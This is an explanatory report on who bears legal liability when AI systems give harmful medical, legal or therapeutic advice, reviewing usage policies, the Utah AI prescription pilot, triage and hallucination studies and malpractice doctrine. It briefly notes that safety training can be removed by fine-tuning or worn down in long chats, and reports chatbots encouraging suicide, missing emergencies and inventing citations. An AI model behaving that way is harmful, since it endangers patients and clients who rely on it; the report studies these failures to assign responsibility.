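# Who is liable when AI gives medical, legal or therapeutic advice: model developers, app companies and licensed professionals

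## Who builds, adapts and uses AI in medicine, law and therapy

Courts use liability rules to decide who pays when someone is harmed by relying on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The question is especially pressing in medicine, law and psychotherapy, because states let only licence holders give certain kinds of advice and because a wrong answer can damage a person's health or lose them their case. Many newer systems are built on foundation models, general AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which other firms can adapt to many uses. The loss from harmful advice may fall on the company that trained the model, the company that built a service around it, the doctor, lawyer or therapist who used it, or, if none of them has to pay, the injured person.

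The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts have only begun to hear the first large batch of injury suits over foundation models. Legislators have started passing statutes, mostly aimed at harms such as chatbot-induced suicide. Until they go further, judges will mostly apply general tort law to a supply chain of several companies.

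### From developer to client

The first party is the developer, the company that trains the model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. A learning algorithm feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. At this stage the model can only predict the next word, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output. Developers use the same methods for safety training. For example, they can measure how often a model encourages suicide and then train it to do so less often. No engineer writes the individual answers, and even the people who produced the weights largely cannot interpret them.

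The deployer is an organisation that uses the model to provide a service to others. It may be a hospital, a law firm or an app company, meaning a firm that builds its own product on another company's model. Most deployers reach the model through an API, a connection that sends text to the developer's servers and returns a reply. The deployer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can have its software retrieve documents (treatment guidelines, statutes, a patient's chart) and give them to the model along with the question. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training a copy further on examples the deployer supplies.

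After the deployer there may be a professional, a person with a licence to practise medicine, law or therapy, and at the end there is always a client. The usual split, when the developer keeps the weights to itself, looks like this:

| Part of the service | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Developer | Developer |
| Safety training | Developer, though a deployer can add to it or weaken it by fine-tuning | Developer; everyone else sees only the resulting behaviour |
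| Model updates | Developer | Developer; a deployer sees the effect if it tests the new version |
| System prompt | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Deployer; developer, if it inspects the traffic |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Deployer and often the professional; developer sees at most the passages that reach the model |
| User screening | Mostly the deployer | Deployer |
| Conversation logs | Deployer, and developer for what its servers keep | The same two, within their privacy terms |
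| The individual case | Professional, where there is one | Professional and client |

Releasing a model's weights openly changes most of these rows. Once a developer posts the weights online, anyone can download, copy and retrain them. The developer can no longer monitor conversations, correct a flaw or cut off a user, and Ramakrishnan notes that someone with modest technical skill can remove the safety training. An app company that runs such a model on its own machines takes over nearly everything except the original training.

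Under closed release, the developer can still scan for suspicious use, require proof of age or professional identity, direct users to mental-health resources, and suspend an app. Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial. Even then, an app company can fine-tune away the safeguards through the API, and the developer will catch this only if it has the capacity to look. Safety training may also weaken over the course of an interaction, which is a problem for therapy apps because they depend on long conversations.

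Often one party knows about a danger and another is able to act on it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user the heights of tall buildings when the user has recently spoken of wanting to die. The question is harmless on its own. The developer can train the model to notice the general pattern, and the app company can set a filter to detect it in the logs. A therapist who knows the user might recognize the danger from much weaker signs, but only if someone shows her the chat.

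Developers try to close this gap by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, requires a qualified person to meaningfully review advice on someone's legal position, diagnosis or treatment before it reaches them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice and, where the law demands one, a licence. The reviewer remains responsible for the advice's accuracy, and the client must be told that AI was involved. The rule does not cover general information, so a deployer may use Claude to explain how a drug works without a reviewer, but needs one to adjust a particular patient's dose.

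OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, bar customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". OpenAI does not define "appropriate". In November 2022 it stopped requiring app companies to register their applications, and it now relies on automated and manual monitoring. A therapy app may therefore run on an OpenAI model without anyone at OpenAI reviewing it first.

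Anthropic concedes in its guidance to app builders, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, that its safety features can fail, and it describes committed partners as "a second line of defense". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* takes a less charitable view, treating such terms as a way for developers to shift liability onto users. Both readings can be right, because the same clause can prompt an app company to hire a clinician and give the developer a defence if the company does not.

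### Four arrangements

Sometimes the developer serves the public directly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a version of the company's chatbot for health questions in January 2026, and in July the company opened the service to adults in the United States. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that the answers reflect them, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). One company holds the weights, the system prompt, the conversation and part of the patient's chart, and patients can use the service without a professional involved. OpenAI presents the service as help in understanding one's own health information. The rule about licensed professionals in its usage policies binds its customers, not OpenAI.

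In the second arrangement, an app company without a professional licence sells the service, typically built on another firm's model. The app company chooses the audience and marketing, writes the system prompt and decides what happens when a user mentions suicide. Only the developer can repair the model, but it may know little about the app beyond the text that passes through its servers. Some app companies pay a clinician to read a portion of the chats, so a professional is involved in the service but not in every conversation.

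A professional may also use AI as a tool, for example when a lawyer has a model draft a brief or a doctor consults one about a diagnosis. The client may never see the model's output. The professional knows the case and can reject a bad suggestion, but she cannot inspect how the model was trained, and her hospital or firm often chose the tool. Developers' policies treat this arrangement as the norm for personal advice. Anthropic exempts internal drafting and research from its review rule as long as the client does not receive the draft itself as advice.

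In the fourth arrangement, which is still rare, a state authorises a service in which AI acts without a professional approving each case. On 6 January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose system renews patients' prescriptions for chronic conditions at $4 each. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system may legally take part in such decisions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

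Utah uses a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months, and the state's professional licensing division is a party to it. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, such agreements can include restitution to users, civil fines, and cure periods, during which a company may correct a violation. Utah had earlier made agreements with ElizaChat, which has a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

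Cabrera (2026), in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, reported in April that the board wanted the Doctronic pilot stopped immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued. In May, months after the launch, officials were still weighing whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the service, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

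As written, state and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not step in, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). By October, the state's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

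### Why a licence matters

States restrict who can practise medicine, law and therapy. Applicants must complete the training, pass the exams and show a board that they are fit to practise. Anyone who does work reserved for these professions without a licence breaks the law. States restrict entry because clients can seldom judge the quality of advice when they receive it.

A licensed professional personally owes duties to each client. She must be competent, keep confidences and, if she is a lawyer, avoid representing opposing interests. She can delegate research to an assistant or an AI system, but she is responsible for what she tells the client. If she fails badly enough, the licensing board can suspend or revoke her licence, which insurance cannot restore even though it may pay a damages award.

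A software company generally has no such licence to lose. It can lose money, customers or access to a model, and it can close one app and open another. Developers probably want a licence holder between their models and the public partly because she can examine the person and the state can discipline her. But in the Utah pilot, no physician approves individual prescriptions after the first 250 renewals in a drug class, and it is unclear whose licence a board would act against if a prescription went wrong.

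### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Most claims over harmful advice are tort claims. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation even if the parties have no contract. The most common tort in these claims is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm for which courts award money.

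A duty of care is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards someone. It generally covers conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but courts recognise it for purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. A professional relationship can be one of them. For example, a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may owe the client the value of the lost claim. By contrast, Ramakrishnan argues that under existing doctrine, negligence law would hold neither the developer nor anyone else liable if an AI sales agent defrauded a consumer, or if a chatbot caused a child severe distress through sexualised conversation, however careless the developer had been. This gap matters for law and therapy because bad legal advice mostly costs money and bad therapy often causes emotional injury.

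Breach means failing to take the required care. Courts compare a doctor with competent doctors in the same specialty, and a company with a reasonable company in its position. Much of the evidence about a developer's conduct is in its own files, including test results, complaints and decisions about which flaws to fix first. Where a chatbot has actively encouraged a minor to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan expects the family could find enough evidence to reach a jury, but the cost and uncertainty of finding it may reduce settlements or deter the family from suing. He would let juries infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is plainly a malfunction.

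To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The first is hard to prove when the client was already ill or in crisis. On the second, Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) describes how developers could argue that a user who got past the safeguards with fine-tuning or elaborate prompts broke the causal link. That argument is much stronger when the user intended misuse than when a patient simply described her symptoms. Several parties can cause the same harm, so proving the case against one does not clear the others.

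Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation and, in product claims, a defect. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is currently the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

Damages are the money a court awards. They cover measurable losses, such as medical bills and missed earnings, and pain and suffering. A court may add punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was far worse than careless.

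### The therapy-app case

In a hypothetical case, an app company with no professional licence sells a therapy app to adults. The app uses a developer's foundation model through an API. The company wrote the system prompt and set the filter that flags worrying chats. A licensed clinician, who is a contractor rather than an employee of the company, reviews the flagged chats.

One night a user in crisis describes her state to the app, which gives her harmful advice. She follows it and suffers lasting physical injury. Her medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to $2 million. Nobody has yet established whether the filter flagged the chat in time for the clinician to act.

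## Which party can prevent which error

In the therapy-app case, each of the three parties may have missed a chance to prevent the injury. The developer's model produced the harmful advice, the app company's filter may have failed to flag the chat, and the clinician may have read it too late. Researchers have tested all of these stages, mostly in medicine and legal research. The most useful experiments change one part of a service, such as the system prompt, and keep the rest the same. If the error rate changes, the party that controls that part could have affected it, though not necessarily more cheaply than the others could.

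### Errors in the model

Chatbots still give some dangerous answers to ordinary medical questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 questions about lung and breathing problems. Each chatbot answered every question twice, in separate conversations, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the first round, they found a major safety error in 3.3% of ChatGPT's answers, 6.0% of Gemini's and 10.0% of Grok's. On the 50 questions that described an emergency, the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases, respectively.

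All three chatbots answered the same questions, so the differences probably come from the products. Developers can evidently reduce missed emergencies. But Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, where the developer controls the system prompt as well as the model. An app company that builds on the same model may get better or worse results.

ChatGPT Health did much worse in a test that drew wide attention. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 patient cases, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. But those 64 responses came from only four cases, two of an asthma attack and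 two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it missed no emergencies in 128 responses. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but fail when the danger lies in how the patient's condition will develop.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues objected that the test had forced the chatbot to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. They ran the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them, the rate was 50% for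 free-text answers and 21% for single letters. Every free-text error was a recommendation to get care the same day, which was graded as too slow. Many free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient still had to check.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not clear it. The results do make the headline figure weak evidence about emergencies in general. If an injured person relies on that figure in court, the developer will probably raise the four cases and the four letters.

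*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports on a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented legal citations did not consistently fall with newer models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

Evidence about a particular model also tends to arrive late. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 medical papers and measured the time from the release of the newest model each paper named to the paper's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify the version. A claimant may therefore find that the most rigorous trials tested a different model from the one that advised her.

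### What the app company can change

An app company can change a model's behavior a good deal with the system prompt alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented cases in which a patient opens with a vague or harmless-sounding complaint and reveals the danger later. Each model was given each case once with no system prompt and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. The models gave self-care advice before hearing anything more from the patient in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction and in none with it.

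The instruction was less effective at uncovering the decisive fact. One patient who suspected food poisoning was a diabetic who had skipped insulin. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. But Hua and colleagues changed only the system prompt, so an app company could have made the improvement in the order of questions and advice by itself.

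Legal research companies have relied more on retrieval from databases of cases and statutes. Some advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions that they had registered in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped but did not eliminate the problem. In one trial query, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In another, the LexisNexis tool applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled, a mistake that a link to a real case would not have prevented.

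Newer results show that error rates depend heavily on how an app company sets up retrieval. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four models and asked the eight resulting systems 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. On data protection law, GPT-5 made such claims in 20% of answers with a keyword search and 36% with a search that matches text by meaning. GPT-4 made them in 31% of answers with the keyword search and 20% with the search by meaning.

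An app company can thus raise or lower the error rate considerably without changing the model, but it has to test the combination it intends to sell. The model also affects the rate, which was 46% for a small Llama model and 8% for GPT-5 when both used the keyword search on the civil code. Das and colleagues did not include commercial products, and an unsupported claim is not always false, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

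Software can also check citations after the model has written them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether five models could find errors inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working through several search steps, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Lawyers may stop reading warnings that are so often wrong, and those who rely entirely on the checker will still miss about one error in six.

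An app company can also set a safety limit in advance and test its product against it. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes such a test of a symptom app, which had to show with 95% confidence that its true under-triage rate was below 5%. The app failed, under-triaging 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%). A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, though the studies defined under-triage differently. None of them reported a serious injury attributable to AI triage. A company whose app fails such a test learns of a danger before any patient is hurt, and that knowledge would matter in a later negligence case.

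Many app builders are much smaller than this. Anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, in OpenAI's online store. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) tested 1,500 medical GPTs, out of 6,233 collected in January 2026, by asking each the same exam-style question five times. An automated grader scored about a quarter of them at 0.8 or lower out of 1 for factual accuracy. User ratings and conversation counts had almost no relation to accuracy, so a patient could not have used them to pick a safer GPT.

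Ogundoyin and colleagues also scored the names, descriptions and suggested questions that the builders had written. By their measure, 49.8% of the GPTs crossed a threshold for misuse under OpenAI's policies, which covered health consultations as well as scams, privacy violations and illicit activities. A GPT can cross this threshold because of how its builder presents it, without giving anyone bad advice. The factual scores do not show how much error the builders added, because they compared the GPTs with ten open-source medical models and not with ordinary ChatGPT. Responsibility for the presentation is easier to assign, because the builder writes it and OpenAI, which runs the store, can remove it.

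### What users leave out

People using a model can miss a condition that the model identifies on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 UK adults, who read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where they would seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used its usual methods, mostly internet search. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right place to seek care in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

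In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, mostly, it seems, because users had not told them enough. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Many users also left the right suggestion out of their final answers. The models were sometimes at fault too. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

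Users mostly cannot prevent these errors, because a person who does not know what is wrong with her cannot know which facts matter. The app company or the developer can make the model ask for those facts and put the most urgent possibility first. They can find out whether this works only by testing with real people. In the trial, simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted how people would do. The models in the trial date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, but high exam scores would not prove it, since exam scores in this trial did not predict how well people did with the models.

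### Crisis responses

A therapy app must recognise a crisis even when the user does not announce one. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health does this, using 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Its banner directing users to a crisis line appeared in only 4. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

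OpenAI runs both the model and the banner, so it could fix the fault in either. In the therapy-app case, the developer controls the model and the app company controls the filter. If the model detected the danger but the filter did not, the app company could have prevented the injury by testing the filter with irrelevant details of this kind. If the model's answer was harmful, the developer could have trained the model to respond differently, and the app company could still have blocked the reply.

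General-purpose chatbots also leave out parts of a proper crisis response. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, clinicians' standards required a complete response in 30 crisis cases. ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12 of them, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. An incomplete response is not necessarily harmful. Graders found major safety errors in 5.6% of all ChatGPT's answers, 10.0% of Gemini's and 16.7% of Doubao's.

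Users may have trouble noticing such failures because a chatbot that sounds caring can seem more skilled than it is. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric encounters. The experts scored on average 37 points higher than the best specialised medical model on objective measures of clinical competence, but the best models matched or exceeded the experts on expressed empathy.

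### Professional review

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both rely on professionals to catch the model's errors. Experiments suggest that professionals catch some errors, and that how many they catch depends partly on what the app shows them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

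When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which citations looked convincing, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is awkward for app companies that offer citations so that professionals can check the model, because a citation can also persuade a professional to accept a mistake.

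*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of review closer to what the developers' policies describe. The system, g-AMIE, runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews a patient without giving individual advice, then drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. An experienced physician edits the draft and decides whether to send it. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 and made it worse in 13.

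Review may still be useful, because g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, which left the physicians few mistakes to correct. They did little better with drafts written by people. Their edits brought no improvement in 80% of cases drafted by other physicians and 83% of those drafted by nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues also caution that the unfamiliar set-up probably understates what clinicians can do. But a physician's signature on a draft is weak evidence that she made it safer. g-AMIE also asked about only 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' list, so a reviewer would sometimes have had to notice a missing question and contact the patient herself.

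Live supervision may work better, though it takes more of a clinician's time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), AMIE, an earlier version of the same approach, interviewed 100 real patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. Supervisors watched every conversation as it happened and never had to stop one. With only 100 patients, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 3%. Unlike most users of therapy apps, all the patients were due to see a clinician afterwards.

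Review also cannot help with cases that never reach the reviewer. Suppose the therapy app's filter flags 70% of dangerous chats and the clinician acts in time on 90% of those. Together they stop 63% of dangerous chats. Even a clinician who always acted in time could stop only 70% unless the app company improved the filter.

### Long chats, updates and false credentials

Some errors depend on how long a conversation runs or how the service presents itself, and single-message tests will not reveal them. Safety training can weaken in a long chat. To prevent this, the developer can train and test the model on long conversations, and the app company can end a session after a certain length or have its filter read the whole chat instead of the latest message.

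A developer can also replace a model while an app is in use. Hua and colleagues used an OpenAI model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the current version. An app built on such a name may start to behave differently even though the app company has changed nothing. The company can guard against this by using a fixed version, where the developer offers one, and repeating its safety tests before switching to another. Users of a public website cannot do this. Xiao and colleagues could not see the exact model version or the system prompt behind any of the three chatbots they tested.

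The app company is also best placed to prevent false claims of a licence, since it chooses the app's name and marketing and can instruct the model to state that it is not a therapist. The developer can train the model to deny having a licence regardless of the system prompt. The table separates experimental results from conclusions based only on who controls each part.

| Error | Who can prevent it, and how | Measured | Inferred |
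|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | Developer, by training; app company, by retrieval and automatic checks; professional, by reading the source | Both the model and the search method change the error rate (Das and colleagues); an automatic checker catches most planted errors but gives many false alarms (Liu and colleagues) | A lawyer who looks up every cited case will catch most invented ones |
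| Missed emergency | Developer, by training; app company, by making the model ask first; professional, if she sees the case in time | Chatbots differ on the same questions (Xiao and colleagues); a system prompt changes whether the model asks before advising (Hua and colleagues) | Asking first leads to fewer injuries |
| False claim to hold a licence | App company, through the name, marketing and system prompt; developer, by training or by removing the app | Half of the sampled medical GPTs crossed a misuse threshold, which covers much more than false credentials (Ogundoyin and colleagues) | How well either company can stop a claim made during a chat |
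| Drift in long chats | Developer, by training on long chats; app company, by limiting sessions or scanning the full log | The tests above did not compare early and late replies | The whole division |
| Harm after a silent model update | Developer, by giving notice and keeping old versions available; app company, by using a fixed version and retesting | Outside testers could not see which version they were using (Xiao and colleagues) | The whole division |

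## Malpractice when a professional relies on AI

To hold a doctor liable, a patient has to prove malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. This applies whether the doctor followed wrong advice from an AI system or rejected advice that turned out to be right.

### A claim against a doctor, step by step

Duty is usually easy to prove, because it arises when a doctor takes on a patient's care, whatever tools she uses. It is harder to prove when a clinician works through an app. In the therapy-app case, the clinician reviews flagged chats and may never have communicated with the user, so she could argue that she never became the user's therapist. If the app company advertised clinical review, the user could respond that they relied on that review.

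Suppose an AI tool attributes a man's chest pain to indigestion, his doctor agrees and sends him home, and he has a heart attack. To prove malpractice, the man needs an expert witness, normally another doctor, to testify that a competent doctor would have tested his heart whatever the tool suggested. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a similar real case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). Heart-screening software classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, the physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the theory that they should have questioned the software's result or reached the correct result themselves.

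The family history gave those physicians a reason for doubt, but doctors often have none. Mello and Guha point out that when a model works well for most patients but badly for one group, it is difficult to prove that a doctor should have distrusted its output for a particular patient.

If the tool correctly warned of a heart attack and the doctor dismissed the warning, the patient's expert must testify that a competent doctor would have acted on it or on the symptoms that triggered it. The record helps the patient's case because it shows that the warning was on the doctor's screen. But doctors dismiss false alarms every day, and the fact that this warning was correct does not prove that dismissing it was careless.

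Either claim can fail for lack of causation. Suppose a cancer patient had a 40% chance of survival with prompt treatment and 10% after the delay, and she dies. She would probably have died even with prompt treatment, so her family recovers nothing under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance, so on a loss of $1 million the family might receive 30%, or $300,000.

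The boards that license physicians apply their own standard when they discipline them. The Federation of State Medical Boards advises these boards, and its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Under this policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and one who departs from it should write down the reason. Following AI without a reason may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well. The policy does not bind courts in malpractice suits, but an expert witness could cite it.

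### When using AI becomes customary

Courts traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care. They asked which methods the physician's branch of the profession "generally recognized and accepted" as customary, according to case law quoted in *A new standard of care for medical liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025). Under that rule, a radiologist is safe from liability for not using AI while few colleagues in her specialty use it, but she risks liability once most of them do.

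In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Courts often follow the institute's restatements but do not have to. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) calls this a fundamental shift in the institute's position. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that custom still counts as evidence but no longer decides the case.

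The change can expose doctors to liability both for not using AI and for trusting it too much. Competent radiologists might come to regard reading certain scans without AI as unacceptable, even while most of their colleagues still do it. They might also regard accepting AI output unchecked as incompetent, even after it has become common. A doctor can therefore lose a malpractice case despite doing what most doctors do, although jurors must still judge her against her peers rather than their own idea of good medicine.

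It will be hard to prove what competent peers think of a particular model when the published trials tested an older one. Practice guidelines could help, because section 6 of the restatement lets a doctor cite compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline to rebut a claim, and a court may find that compliance sufficient. If a specialty society set rules for when radiologists may overrule an AI flag, a radiologist who followed them would have a much stronger defence.

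### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Most malpractice cases settle, so researchers have used invented cases to learn how jurors might treat AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said that missing something AI catches could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants were more lenient if the AI had missed the abnormality too, or if they learned the AI's error rates.

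Error rates matter because an AI tool's flag may be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and a tool catches 90% of bleeds but wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. It flags 18 real bleeds and 98 healthy scans, so only about one flag in six is right. A juror who hears only that "the AI saw it" may think the radiologist ignored an almost certain bleed.

The same team then varied when and how often the radiologist read the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors found that she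 had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

With roughly 140 people in each group, the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap in a real courtroom is much less certain, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Even after two readings, more than half the mock jurors sided against the radiologist.

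An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to judge a physician who had received an AI system's recommendation for a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation to give the standard dose reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation to give a non-standard dose did not protect her in the same way.

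*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American experiments suggest fear of malpractice suits would encourage doctors to follow AI, contrary to the common assumption. Lay jurors in those experiments were harder on doctors who rejected its advice, which gives a radiologist a reason to defer even when she thinks the AI is wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the two-readings study, says this leads to needless follow-up tests and anxiety for patients. In the imagined 1,000 scans, a radiologist who always deferred to the AI would send 98 healthy people for more tests.

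### What 51 court decisions imply for developers

Mello and Guha of Stanford reviewed 803 court cases and closely studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups.

Some patients have sued over software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing drug-ordering screen made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they had not. In another case, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software's functions were administrative.

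Other patients sued after a physician or technician had consulted software about a diagnosis or treatment. These cases are the closest to a doctor asking a foundation model for advice. Some courts allowed negligence claims against developers, but in *Sampson* the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence agreement left the final decision to physicians and because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

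The remaining cases involved software in devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. In one, a patient died of a morphine overdose after someone reprogrammed a pump incorrectly, and the defendants were the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

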